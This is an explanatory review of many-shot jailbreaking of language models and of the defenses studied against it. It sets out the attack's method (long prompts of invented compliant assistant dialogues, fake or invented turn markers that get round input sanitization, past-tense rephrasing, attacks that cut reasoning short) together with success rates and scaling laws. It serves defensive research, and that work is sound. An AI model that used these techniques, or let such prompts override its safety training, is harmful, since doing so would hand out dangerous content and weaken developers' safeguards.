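# Defending language models against many-shot jailbreaking: training the model or changing the prompt

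## How many-shot jailbreaking works and where a defender can intervene

Developers train large language models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply anyway. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker fills a long prompt with invented dialogues in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adds the real question at the end. Each invented question and answer is one shot. A safety-trained model will usually still refuse after a handful of shots, but after hundreds it tends to continue the pattern and answer the real question.

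Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, made the attack public in April 2024 after warning other developers. The attack is strong because the context window, the amount of text that a model can take in at once, has grown. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary for general readers, windows held about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at the start of 2023, and some held 1,000,000 or more by the time of publication. Other researchers had already tried the attack with a few examples, and longer windows made room for hundreds.

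Developers can defend against many-shot jailbreaking by training the model to resist it, or by screening and changing the prompt before it reaches the model. How well either defense works depends largely on how the attack gets stronger as the prompt gets longer.

### Turn markers and in-context learning

A chat model reads a whole conversation as one string of text. Special tokens called turn markers show where each speaker begins and ends, and they usually distinguish a system role (the operator's instructions), a user and an assistant. According to *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025), a model learns in the later stages of its training that system text carries authority, that user text may contain anything, including typing errors, insults and harmful requests, and that assistant text nearly always shows the model's own well-behaved replies. An attacker who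 can write text under the assistant's marker can therefore pass it off to the model as its own earlier replies.

The plain form of the attack requires API access, as Anil, Durmus and colleagues note in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, a NeurIPS 2024 paper from Anthropic and its collaborators. The ordinary chat applications of the time did not let users insert invented assistant turns.

The genuine markers help an attacker but are not essential. Anil and colleagues recorded a model's internal activity at the user and assistant markers in 1,000 conversations and computed the average difference between the two. They then replaced the markers in other conversations with unrelated words. Over the first few exchanges, the activity at these words came to align with that difference. The model had learned from the text alone which word stood for which speaker, so a long prompt can restore the cue that a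 defender removes by stripping out the real markers.

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a rule from the prompt without any change to its weights (the numbers that training sets). For example, a model given a list of English words with their French translations will translate the next English word into French without being told to. Users also depend on this ability for summarization, arithmetic and many unusual formatting tasks. Many-shot jailbreaking uses the same ability, but the examples in the prompt show compliance with harmful requests.

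Anil and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring how performance improves with the number of examples on six question-answering datasets unrelated to harm. The improvement followed the same type of curve as the attack. This suggests a shared mechanism, though two processes can produce curves of the same shape for different reasons. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family also needed fewer shots, as one would expect if they learn faster from context. If the mechanism is shared, anything that stops the model from learning bad behavior from examples may also stop it from learning useful behavior.

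In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) doubt that in-context learning fully explains why many-shot jailbreaking works. They tested prompts of up to 128,000 tokens on open Llama and Qwen models, varying the number of examples while holding the total length fixed. Success depended on the prompt's length and little on the number of examples. As prompts grew longer, success peaked early, then fell, and recovered near the limit of the context window. On the Llama models, harmless examples worked at least as well as harmful ones, which is hard to explain if the model simply copies a harmful pattern.

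Their main experiments, however, opened each prompt with a malicious instruction. When the opening instruction was harmless, the models largely resisted, though less so near the maximum length. The results therefore describe a mixture of attacks more than plain many-shot jailbreaking. A version of Llama 3.1 8B without instruction tuning (training to follow requests and behave as an assistant) also gave more harmful answers after harmful examples and kept resisting after harmless ones, as the in-context account predicts. Most likely, copying drives the plain attack, and length alone also weakens refusals in some models. A defense that looks only for harmful examples would miss the effect of length.

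### The 2024 results on Claude 2.0

The baseline for later work comes from Claude 2.0, a 2023 model that is now several generations old. Anil and colleagues summarize their results by saying that the attack did not work on it at 5 shots and worked consistently at 256, on tasks ranging from insulting the user to giving violent or deceitful content. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that a judge rated as producing the harmful behavior. For harmful requests, the judge was Claude 2.0 itself, prompted with about a dozen labeled examples, and it agreed with human labels on roughly 98% of 2,000 test answers. The rates for four categories of harmful request rose as follows.

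| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

Most attempts to elicit violent content still failed at 205 shots, so "consistent" overstates the attack's success on those requests. For insults, around 8 shots were enough for a success rate above 50%, and 256 raised it above 90%. On yes-or-no questions that probe for psychopathic traits, about 128 shots raised the rate to nearly 100% for Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, so the weakness was not specific to one company's training methods.

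A separate part of the team repeated the attack with its own code on HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. At 128 shots, the attack succeeded on 31% of 200 requests. The best earlier black-box attack, PAIR, had succeeded on 2% with the same model. PAIR uses a second language model to keep rewriting the request and, like any black-box attack, requires only the ability to send prompts and read answers. The two figures are not perfectly comparable because the 2% came from HarmBench's own evaluation and the 31% from a run judged by GPT-4. Using GPT-4 probably understates the newer attack's success rate, since it called fewer answers harmful than HarmBench's labels did when the two disagreed.

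### The power law

Success rates are easy to understand and poor at showing small changes. In the violent category the rate was exactly zero from 1 shot to 16, and a defender who looked only at that column could not have told whether the attack was gaining ground. Researchers therefore also measure the negative log-likelihood, or NLL. They take a harmful answer written in advance, ask what probability P the model assigns to it after the prompt, and compute

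NLL = −ln P.

An NLL of 4 corresponds to a probability of about 2%, an NLL of 0.5 to about 61%, and an NLL of 0 to 100%. A lower NLL means a stronger attack. Researchers can use NLL to detect changes in an attack's strength even when successes are too rare to observe. Ackerman and Panickssery point out that it also lets researchers extrapolate to prompts too long for the model's context window.

One weakness of NLL is that it tracks particular wordings, so a model can become less likely to produce one harmful answer and still readily produce another. Anil and colleagues saw a similar problem when reinforcement learning raised the NLL of benign test answers too, probably because the model's style had drifted away from the wording of the test set. Measuring NLL also requires access to the model's probabilities. Anil and colleagues lacked this access for Google DeepMind's models, so they could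 not include them in their comparison. The success rate is closer to what an attacker would get, so a defense should do well on both measures.

Plotted against the number of shots n, the average NLL in these experiments follows a power law:

NLL = C n^(−α) + K.

C sets the starting level. At one shot the formula gives C + K, so a larger C means a model that begins further from compliance. The exponent α sets how fast additional shots wear that resistance down. K is the floor that the NLL approaches as the number of shots grows without limit. When K is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives

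log NLL = log C − α log n,

which is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes. Its intercept is log C and its downward slope is α, hence the habit in this literature of asking whether a defense changes "the intercept" or "the slope". Ackerman and Panickssery found the same relationship on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with three sets of attack examples. The formula breaks down at zero shots, where the first term becomes infinite, and Anil and colleagues also give a bounded version, C(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K, in which a further constant n_c keeps the starting value finite.

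An invented example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose that an attack succeeds once the NLL falls to 0.5. Solving the power law for n gives the number of shots the attacker needs:

n = (C / (0.5 − K))^(1/α).

With C = 4, α = 0.5 and K = 0, that is 8 squared, or 64 shots. The table changes one quantity at a time. Its last column assumes 340 tokens per shot, roughly the average in Anil and colleagues' longest prompts of harmful requests, which contained 205 shots in nearly 70,000 tokens.

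| Change to the model | C | α | K | Shots needed | Approximate prompt length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 64 | 22,000 tokens |
| Double C | 8 | 0.5 | 0 | 256 | 87,000 tokens |
| Halve α | 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 4,096 | 1.4 million tokens |
| Raise K above 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | No number suffices | None |

Doubling C makes the attacker write four times as much. This helps if the context window is small, but a million-token window easily holds 256 shots. Halving α makes the required prompt too long even for that window, and an α close to zero would keep the NLL near its starting value however long the prompt became. A defense that changes only the intercept therefore just delays the attack. Anil and colleagues reach the same conclusion and say that a lasting fix has to reduce the slope or raise K.

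The power law may overstate how much a higher intercept delays an attack. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different formula, in which the model starts with a prior probability for each kind of behavior the text might be displaying and updates it with every example. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the odds start at 1,000 to 1 against a compliant assistant and that each shot doubles the odds in its favor. About ten shots bring the odds to even. If training made the starting odds a thousand times worse for the attacker, the attacker would need only about ten more shots, whereas under the power law the number of shots required would be multiplied.

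On seven instruction-tuned models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, most differences in fit between the Bayesian formula and its competitors, including the power law, were not statistically significant. On small models trained on artificial data, the Bayesian formula was best at predicting the rest of a curve from its first 5%. Under both the Bayesian formula and the power law, giving the attacker a worse starting point only increases the number of shots the attack needs. Forecasts of that number deserve more caution, particularly when they reach far beyond the range of shots used to fit the curve.

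### Where a defender can intervene

Shortening the context window would stop the attack, but Anthropic and Anil et al. both reject this because it would also rule out the long inputs that make these models useful. A defender has three remaining options: changing the model's weights, changing the text of the prompt, or putting a classifier in front of the model.

A training-based defense changes the weights before anyone uses the model. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model attack prompts paired with the answers they want, usually refusals, and adjust the weights to make those answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a scoring system rewards the acceptable ones and penalizes the harmful ones. In the power law, training could raise C, lower α or raise K. Anil and colleagues found that training changed the intercept but not the slope,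 while Ackerman and Panickssery report a flatter slope. Any resistance that training produces is part of the weights, so it is also present in copies that people run on their own machines.

Prompt modification changes what the model reads and leaves its weights unchanged. An operator can put a written warning before and after the user's text, which Anil and colleagues call the Cautionary Warning Defense, or add examples of an assistant refusing harmful requests, known as the In-Context Defense. Input sanitization strips the special turn markers from user-supplied text so that the invented dialogue no longer looks like real conversation history. All of these defenses require control over the path between user and model, so a company can enforce them on a model it hosts but not on copies that others run from downloaded weights.

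An input classifier judges whether a prompt is an attack before the user gets an answer. It can be a separate model or a small probe that reads the main model's internal activity. It doesn't change the curve. If it catches an attack, the number of shots no longer matters. An attack it misses reaches the main model, which then has only the resistance provided by its training and the rest of the prompt. Anil and colleagues observe that hundreds of consecutive invented turns are conspicuous, which gives attackers a reason to disguise them. The classifier can also wrongly block a user who pastes in a long, innocent transcript.

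## The case for training the model to resist

Supporters of training want the resistance to be part of the model, so that it is present wherever the model is run. Ackerman and Panickssery make this argument for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer of an open-weight model cannot count on others to clean the prompts. A trained model also needs no separate component to detect the attack's format before it answers. Because training adds no text to the prompt, each request takes the same amount of computation as before.

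Portability mainly benefits companies that build products on an open model and want it to withstand attacks from their own users. It offers limited protection against people who have the weights. As Ackerman and Panickssery acknowledge, they can undo any safety fine-tuning, and someone willing to do that doesn't need a many-shot prompt.

It is also doubtful that training frees the defender from having to know the attack's format. The standard method is adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks paired with the right responses. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, a study from OpenAI, write its goal as

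min_f E_(x,y) [ max_(t ∈ T) L(f(t(x)), y) ].

Here f is the model, x a prompt, y the right response, and L the loss, which grows as the model's response departs from y. T is the set of alterations t that an attacker can make to the prompt. The inner part of the formula gives the loss under the most damaging alteration, and training adjusts the model to minimize the average of that loss. In many-shot jailbreaking, x would be a harmful request, y a refusal, and t the step that puts invented dialogues in front of the request.

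Zaremba and colleagues object that training a model against attacks takes a lot of computing power and, more fundamentally, that developers have to know the attacks in advance. Developers cannot list every possible attack, so they train against the known ones and attackers find others. A trained model may not have to recognize an attack's format when it answers, but its developers had to anticipate that format when they assembled the training data.

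### How Ackerman and Panickssery trained Llama 3.1 8B

Ackerman and Panickssery made the most detailed public attempt to train a model to resist many-shot jailbreaking. They fine-tuned all the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, in a single pass over about 4,000 examples. In pilot runs, validation loss had stopped falling at about that number.

The attack examples contained between 1 and 40 shots, as far as the context window allowed. In each example, the assistant misbehaved in the shots, then refused the harmful question or answered without an insult in its last reply. The researchers computed the loss only on that last reply. The earlier bad replies were part of the prompt, so the model was not trained to produce them.

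Half of the attack examples used the model's real turn markers. The other half put the whole fake conversation inside a single user turn, with invented speaker labels that changed from one example to the next. These examples prepared the model for attackers who have to invent markers because the input is sanitized. In the formula above, this widened T to include attacks with unfamiliar labels, but the researchers drew attacks from a fixed recipe instead of searching for the most damaging one.

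The rest of the data was ordinary conversations, where the model trained on an assistant's normal replies, and number sequences. Each number sequence gave worked examples of a task in the user's turn, and the model had to supply the next answer. A model trained only on attacks could lower its loss by ignoring every example in a prompt, which the number sequences penalize.

Ackerman and Panickssery also tried computing the loss on the fake assistant's replies, hoping the model would learn to tell fake turns from real ones more sharply. This flattened the slopes remarkably well, and the model's own answers still looked good. But they dropped the method because it trains the model to predict harmful text, and they judged the risk of teaching bad behavior too great.

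The researchers' other alternatives failed. *Role embeddings making authorship more salient to LLMs*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes adding a "color" to the model's internal representation of each token to show which speaker it came from, so that the model would not mistake an attacker's text for its own replies. When the researchers added these signals to an already trained model, the signals were either too weak to matter or strong enough to disrupt normal processing as well. Training the model with the signals in place never reliably beat plain fine-tuning. In one test, the model learned to identify the assistant's tokens perfectly but became no more resistant to many-shot attacks. Identifying who wrote a passage and resisting its influence appear to be separate skills, at least in a model of this size.

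*The Illusion of Role Separation* gives another reason to doubt that fine-tuning teaches a model to recognize who is speaking. When fine-tuned models had to tell system text from user text, they often relied on shortcuts, such as the type of task or how close a passage was to the start of the prompt. More varied training data removed some of these shortcuts but generally led to repeated patching. Ackerman and Panickssery's changing labels are another way of varying the training data. They may have taught the model a general rule about quoted conversations or only a wider set of surface cues, and testing with more random labels cannot fully determine which.

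### Slopes and verdicts

The tests used three sets of harmful requests and one set in which the assistant insults the user. For each set, the researchers built 100 attacks and increased the number of shots in steps of two, up to the most that reliably fitted in what they believed was the model's context window. The maximum was 48 shots, except for the third harmful set, where it was 28. To represent input sanitization, they replaced the genuine markers in the attacks with random ones. The slopes were as follows.

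| Attack set | Untuned | Sanitized only | Tuned only | Tuned and sanitized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful 1 | −0.056 | −0.046 | −0.029 | −0.033 |
| Harmful 2 | −0.032 | −0.011 | +0.036 | +0.010 |
| Harmful 3 | −0.036 | −0.025 | +0.006 | +0.003 |
| Insults | −0.057 | −0.062 | +0.003 | +0.027 |

A negative slope means that the harmful answer becomes more probable as the shots accumulate. This happened on all four sets in the untuned model. Sanitization slowed the increase on the harmful sets but not on the insult set. After tuning, the slope on three of the four sets was zero or slightly positive, so additional shots no longer helped the attacker and sometimes made the harmful answer less probable. On the first harmful set, tuning roughly halved the slope but left it clearly negative, and adding sanitization did not flatten it further.

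Anil and colleagues' training raised only the intercept, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery's mainly changed the slope and slightly lowered the intercept on two of the harmful sets. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference to their examples with invented markers, because without them the tuned model did not generalize beyond its training set.

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that as harmful examples accumulate, the model's internal representation of the same harmful question moves further and further from the region associated with safe behavior. A flat slope could mean that training has stopped this drift, or that the drift continues and the model has learned to refuse anyway. The slope alone cannot distinguish the two, and only the first would give much reason to expect the model to resist at untested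 lengths.

Ackerman and Panickssery also had the models answer the final question of the longest attacks. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo each classified every answer as appropriate or inappropriate. The table gives the percentage each classified as appropriate, and the attack success rate is 100 minus that percentage.

| Attack set | Untuned | Sanitized only | Tuned only | Tuned and sanitized |
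|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful 1 | 56 / 54 | 99 / 99 | 98 / 98 | 98 / 97 |
| Harmful 2 | 71 / 71 | 100 / 100 | 99 / 99 | 100 / 100 |
| Harmful 3 | 79 / 78 | 100 / 100 | 96 / 96 | 100 / 99 |
| Insults | 4 / 3 | 27 / 46 | 100 / 97 | 99 / 98 |

Tuning nearly eliminated the attack at this length. The clearest gain was on insults, where the attack succeeded almost every time against the untuned model. But on the three harmful sets, sanitization alone worked as well as tuning. Those three sets alone would give little reason to retrain a hosted model whose operator can strip the markers.

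Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that sanitization worked because their 8-billion-parameter model may have been too weak to understand a conversation with unfamiliar labels. If so, a larger model would follow the conversation and become vulnerable again. This fits Anil and colleagues' finding that a model can learn from the text alone which word stands for which speaker. Ackerman and Panickssery did not tune a larger model, so their explanation remains a conjecture.

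An attack's slope can also be a poor guide to its success rate. On the first harmful set, the sanitized attack against the untuned model had a slope of −0.046, close to that of the ordinary attack, but was judged successful only about 1% of the time. The harmful answer was becoming more probable, but the model still rarely gave it. The samples are also small, so even zero successes in 100 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and an attacker can keep trying new questions.

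Tuning did not make the model refuse more harmless requests on a standard test, and the model could still learn a new task from examples. However, its style in long, friendly conversations changed.

### A ceiling of 48 shots

The test attacks were about as long as the longest ones in training, so the results are weak evidence about much longer prompts. Ackerman and Panickssery give the model's context window as 8,192 tokens and name its small size as a limitation of their study. But Meta's specifications list 128k tokens for the 8B model, according to Microsoft's catalog page *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, which carries Meta's table for the whole family. NVIDIA also gives 128,000 tokens for the Instruct version. The previous generation, Llama 3 8B, had a window of about 8,000 tokens, according to Gradient, a developer that produced an extended version of it. Ackerman and Panickssery may have given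 the older model's figure by mistake.

The difference matters because Ackerman and Panickssery forecast when the tuned model would fail. On the first harmful set, where the slope stayed negative, they estimate that jailbreaks begin once the NLL falls to about 1.0. They expect the tuned model to reach that level at around 2^8, or 256, shots, which would take about 32,000 tokens. They describe this as four times the model's window, but it is a quarter of the window that Meta specifies, so by their forecast the tuned model would fail on prompts well within the length it can accept.

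The forecast is rough. It works out if the slopes give the change in the fitted line per doubling of the number of shots. The tuned model starts at 1.25, and eight doublings at −0.029 each bring it to about 1.02. Within the slope's 95% confidence interval, the line could reach 1.0 anywhere from about 160 to nearly 1,900 shots.

The threshold is even less certain. The same fitted lines put the untuned model under sanitized attack at about 0.86 after 48 shots, when the judges still accepted 99% of its answers. If jailbreaks began at 0.86, it would take more than 10,000 shots to jailbreak the tuned model, far more than fit in its context window. Running the attack at 256 or 1,000 shots, which would fit, would answer the question far better than extrapolating.

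Ackerman and Panickssery offer two replies to the worry about length. First, Anil and colleagues saw no change in slope in larger models with up to hundreds of shots, so a slope that is flat at 48 shots may well stay flat. Second, if the slope did turn downward, training on longer attacks might correct it. *LongSafety* (2024) offers some support for the second reply. In its experiments, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on long safety examples improved safety on both long and short inputs, and worked better than fine-tuning on a short version of the same data. Neither reply helps with the first harmful set, where the slope was already downward.

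### Meta's account of Llama 3

Meta reports success against longer attacks and on a much larger model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its technical paper on the Llama 3.1 family, describes the same basic recipe as Ackerman and Panickssery's. Meta added to its supervised fine-tuning data examples in which safe behavior follows demonstrations of unsafe behavior. It says this "significantly" reduced the violation rate (the share of responses that break a safety policy) and effectively neutralized longer attacks, even those with 256 shots, with little or no effect on false refusals and most measures of helpfulness.

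To test the result, Meta built an artificial chat history of unsafe requests and answers and ended it with an unrelated request. It compared Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in the family, with competing systems. Meta reported that the model was significantly safer than one competitor but had more false refusals, and that it was safer than another and had fewer false refusals.

The second comparison goes beyond what Meta measured. It covers violations and false refusals on two long-context benchmarks, one of which is the many-shot test. Meta measured violations directly on that test but not false refusals, because it had no set of harmless borderline prompts for it.

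Outsiders cannot check even that, because the benchmarks are internal. Meta acknowledges that nobody else can reproduce the numbers, and left the competitors unnamed for that reason. In describing the mitigation, Meta does not say how many training examples it used, how long they were or whether they included invented turn markers. It gives no before-and-after figures, and no curve of violations against shots to show whether the mitigation changed the slope or only the intercept. The published comparison also covers only the 405B model, although most people who run Llama on their own machines use a smaller one.

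The closest outside evidence is discouraging. The model that Ackerman and Panickssery call "untuned" was Meta's released Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had presumably been through the training Meta describes. At 48 shots, it still gave inappropriate answers to about 45% of attacks from the first harmful set and to nearly all of the insult attacks.

Both results can be true. Meta found that its 8B models needed a larger share of safety data than its 70B models to reach comparable safety, so the same mitigation may work better at 405B. The tests also differ, since Meta's used unsafe requests and its training may not have covered insulting a user. Still, Meta's claim about 256 shots should not be extended to the smaller models, where portable resistance matters most.

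### Reasoning models

Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer, and developers can control how long they do so. Zaremba and colleagues tested whether longer reasoning makes a model harder to attack. They used OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, 2024 models that several newer generations have since replaced, and did not train them against the attacks. The models had only their general safety training and any rules in the prompt to guide them.

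Most of the many-shot tests used arithmetic and mathematics problems, where it is clear whether an attack has worked. The attacker controlled a marked passage that the model had been told to ignore, and filled it with examples of wrong answers to make the model answer 42, add one to the correct answer, or multiply it by seven. Longer attacks succeeded more often, but at any fixed length the success rate fell toward zero as the model spent more time reasoning. When the target was seven times the correct answer, a little extra reasoning first made the attack more successful, probably because the model couldn't follow the attacker's pattern without it.

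The results for harmful requests are less clear. The attack succeeded less than 5% of the time on questions from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark of prohibited requests. When the researchers put the same questions in the past tense, a phrasing that models refuse less readily, the rate rose to as much as 25%, and longer reasoning did not obviously help. Zaremba and colleagues looked at the answers and concluded that the task was ambiguous, since a question about how something was once done can have a legitimate general answer. This is plausible, but the strongest many-shot result still applies only to problems with a single correct solution, and dangerous requests are often less clear-cut.

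A separate exercise with human attackers suggests that more reasoning does help a model resist producing harmful content, within limits. Forty people tried to make o1-preview break its policies on subjects such as extremism and self-harm, without knowing how much reasoning the model was doing. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest, but the three middle levels barely differed from one another. The testers devised their own attacks, so the exercise does not directly measure resistance to many-shot jailbreaking.

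Attackers can also target the model's reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues tested a 64-shot attack meant to make the model reason less, and o1-mini was far more vulnerable than o1-preview. They note that an operator can watch for unusually short reasoning. Their standard many-shot attack was not designed specifically for these models, and they say both models can be broken.

This approach gives up an advantage of training because longer reasoning adds expense and delay to every request. Unlike adversarial training, though, it doesn't require the developer to foresee the attack. The model still has to know which rules apply and to tell instructions from other material in its prompt, and Zaremba and colleagues note that longer reasoning provides neither ability. Many-shot jailbreaking exploits a failure to tell instructions from other material when the model takes an invented dialogue for its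 own history.

Later tests on other attacks narrow the claim further. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found that longer reasoning helped smaller open-source reasoning models resist prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the model reads) and attempts to extract protected information. But if the attacker could see the reasoning, more of it made the models less robust. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its reasoning, so this form of resistance may be weakest in the downloaded copies that supporters of training most want to protect.

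*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) suggests that reasoning helps most when a model has already been trained to resist attacks. In its tests of models that take both images and text, one model gained little from longer reasoning when attackers altered its images, but gained significantly once researchers had trained its image-processing component to resist such changes. The paper proposes that a model can resist an attack by reasoning only if it can already follow its instructions reasonably well when given the altered input. If the same holds for long text prompts, developers would still need training like Ackerman and Panickssery's before extra reasoning could help much.

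## The case for changing the prompt

A company that builds a product on someone else's model usually cannot retrain it, but it can add text to what its users send, and can do so on the day it learns of an attack. In *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) make this point about their own defense, which needs only a model's ordinary conversation interface. If the added text causes trouble, the company can reword or remove it just as quickly.

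Adding two short warnings to the prompt cut the success rate of a 205-shot attack on Claude 2.0 from 61% to 2%. On Llama 3.1 8B, adding a single example of a refusal cut the attack success rate from 63.5% to 4.2%. Ackerman and Panickssery got smaller drops on harmful requests by training the model, but their attacks were shorter and succeeded less often to begin with. On insults, their training produced a larger drop than either prompt change.

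Some added text doesn't work, though. Putting twenty refusals at the start of the prompt hardly weakened the attack on Claude 2.0. The wording and position of the text seem to matter a lot, but researchers have not yet established why.

### In-Context Defense

The In-Context Defense puts examples of refusal in the prompt, which should teach the model to refuse just as the attack's examples of compliance teach it to comply. Wei and colleagues collect a few harmful requests and put them to the model directly, so that it refuses. They then place these requests and refusals before the user's message. The same examples work for every user and don't have to be on the same subject as the user's request.

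One or two refusals worked well against some other kinds of jailbreak. Attacks that attach a machine-optimized string of characters to the request succeeded 60% of the time against Vicuna 7B, a small open model. One refusal reduced this to 12%, and two to 4%. Against PAIR, the attack that keeps rewriting the request, two refusals only reduced the success rate from 59% to 48%.

Wei and colleagues also tested the defense on Vicuna against a short version of many-shot jailbreaking, in which up to ten harmful examples followed the refusals. The attack success rates were as follows.

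| Refusals placed first | 1 harmful example | 5 harmful examples | 10 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 45% | 87% |
| 1 | 2% | 38% | 59% |
| 2 | 1% | 36% | 56% |

The refusals nearly eliminated an attack with one example, but more than half of the ten-example attacks still succeeded. The theory behind the defense helps to explain this. It treats the model as a mixture of a harmful source of text, P_H, and a safe one, P_S:

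P = λP_H + (1 − λ)P_S.

Here λ is the weight of the harmful source, which safety training makes small. Each example in the prompt is evidence about which source is speaking. The strength of that evidence is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two sources give to the example's answer, and Δ is its minimum. To bring the model within ε of the harmful source's level of risk, it is enough for an attacker to supply

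k ≥ [ln 2 + ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε)] / Δ

harmful examples. For a defender who wants to bring the model equally close to the safe source, the formula has 1 − λ in place of λ. With the invented values λ = 0.001, ε = 0.05 and Δ = 1, the attacker needs 11 examples and the defender only 4, because the model is mostly safe to start with.

These numbers assume that only one side supplies examples. Suppose instead that the prompt contains n harmful examples and m refusals, each with exactly the strength Δ. Under the same assumptions, the odds in favor of the harmful source become

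[λ / (1 − λ)] × e^(Δ(n − m)).

Each refusal now cancels one harmful example. The defender's initial advantage is fixed, but an attacker with a long context window can keep adding examples. The formula depends only on the totals n and m, so it also predicts that the position of the refusals makes no difference.

On Vicuna, refusals cancelled harmful examples roughly one for one, though they did a little better than that. With two refusals in place, ten harmful examples succeeded about as often as six would have without a defense, an estimate interpolated from the undefended rates.

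Anil and colleagues then tried the defense against much longer attacks on Claude 2.0. They took 20 harmful questions that were not part of the attack, recorded the model's refusals, checked them by hand and put the 20 question-refusal pairs at the start of every prompt. At 205 shots, the success rate fell from 61% to 54%. With 256 test questions, chance alone could produce a difference that small, but the rate fell slightly at every length they tested, so the effect is probably real. The theory predicts an effect of about this size, since canceling 20 of 205 shots leaves the attacker with 185.

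A defender could add more refusals as the attack gets longer, but Anil and colleagues consider this impractical because the defender would have to match the number of refusals to the length of each attack.

### The Cautionary Warning Defense

The Cautionary Warning Defense, Anil and colleagues' own proposal, uses instructions instead of examples. It adds a paragraph before the user's text, which in an attack contains the invented dialogues and the real question. The paragraph warns the model that the question may try to trick it into going against its values. It asks the model to reflect before answering and allows it to refuse, but adds that the question may be harmless. A one-sentence reminder to "only reply if it does not conflict with your principles" follows the user's text.

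Anil and colleagues describe this as closely related to an earlier defense for ChatGPT. Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) proposed that defense in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*. It uses an instruction in the prompt to remind the model to behave safely.

At 205 shots, the two warnings cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%, and the rate stayed low at every length from 8 shots up. If the test at 205 shots used all 256 questions, 2% is about five successes, which is compatible with a true rate between roughly 0.6% and 4.5%.

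This test measured only success rates, so it does not show whether the warnings changed the slope or only the intercept. As with Ackerman and Panickssery's sanitized prompts, the slope could still be negative even if the success rate is very low.

The research paper by Anil and colleagues reports the fall from 61% to 2% for the Cautionary Warning Defense, but some accounts credit it to a classifier. The confusion probably began with the public summary of the work, which reports success with "classification and modification of the prompt" and then gives the two percentages for "one such technique" without naming it. The Decoder, an AI news site, accordingly attributed the result to a technique that classifies and modifies the prompt. In the experiment, a classifier graded the model's answers, but none screened the prompts, so the result does not show how well a classifier would detect many-shot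 jailbreaking.

The paper is also unclear about which requests the percentages cover. The main text ties them to the deception category, while the appendix describes 256 questions drawn from all the harm categories. The undefended rates suggest that the appendix is right. At 205 shots, the attack on Claude 2.0 succeeded on 72.7% of deceptive requests, but its average across the four published categories was 59.2%, much closer to the 61% in this test. The 2% therefore probably covers all the harm categories. Anil and colleagues do not break it down by category, so the remaining successes could be concentrated in one of them.

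When Anthropic announced the attack in April 2024, it had already added some mitigations to its systems. It did not say whether these included the warnings, and it was still studying how changes to the prompt affected its models' usefulness.

### SafeEnd and temporary fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues' 2026 defense, SafeEnd, also uses an example of refusal, but it adds only one and places it after the user's final question. The example is a short, generic question about getting around a system's security checks, followed by a two-sentence refusal. It stays the same for every model and attack.

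The idea came from the drift in internal representations described earlier. Chen and colleagues recorded the activity of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B at the end of a fixed harmful question and plotted it along axes that separate harmful requests from harmless ones. After one harmful example, the question lay among the harmful requests, and the model refused it. After 2, 4 and 8 examples, it lay progressively closer to the harmless requests, and after 16 it lay among them. On this account, the attack succeeds because the model comes to represent a harmful question as a harmless one.

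The proposed explanation is that reading examples works like temporary fine-tuning. If an attacker could fine-tune the model on N harmful examples, its weights would change from θ to

θ − α Σ ∇L_i,

where L_i is the loss on example i, ∇L_i is the gradient (the direction in which changing the weights raises that loss fastest), and α sets the size of the step. Each step makes the harmful answers more probable. Drawing on earlier theoretical work, Chen and colleagues argue that examples in a prompt have a similar effect on the model's internal activity. The stored weights stay the same, and the effect disappears when the conversation ends. To a first approximation, the representation Z of the final question x shifts by

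ΔZ(x) ≈ −(η/N) Σ ∇Z(x) ∇L_i,

where η is the size of the implied step. A refusal should add a shift in the opposite direction, giving a total of

ΔZ(x) ≈ ΔZ_harm(x) + ΔZ_safe(x).

The defense works only if one refusal outweighs dozens or hundreds of harmful examples. Chen and colleagues reason that safety training has already taught the model to answer many different harmful requests with much the same refusal. An example of that refusal would then push the model strongly in one direction, while the harmful examples would push it more weakly and in scattered directions. Chen and colleagues do not measure either effect.

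The theory as written also does not explain why a longer attack is stronger, unless η grows with the number of shots. Its formula for the shift divides by N, so it gives the average effect of the examples.

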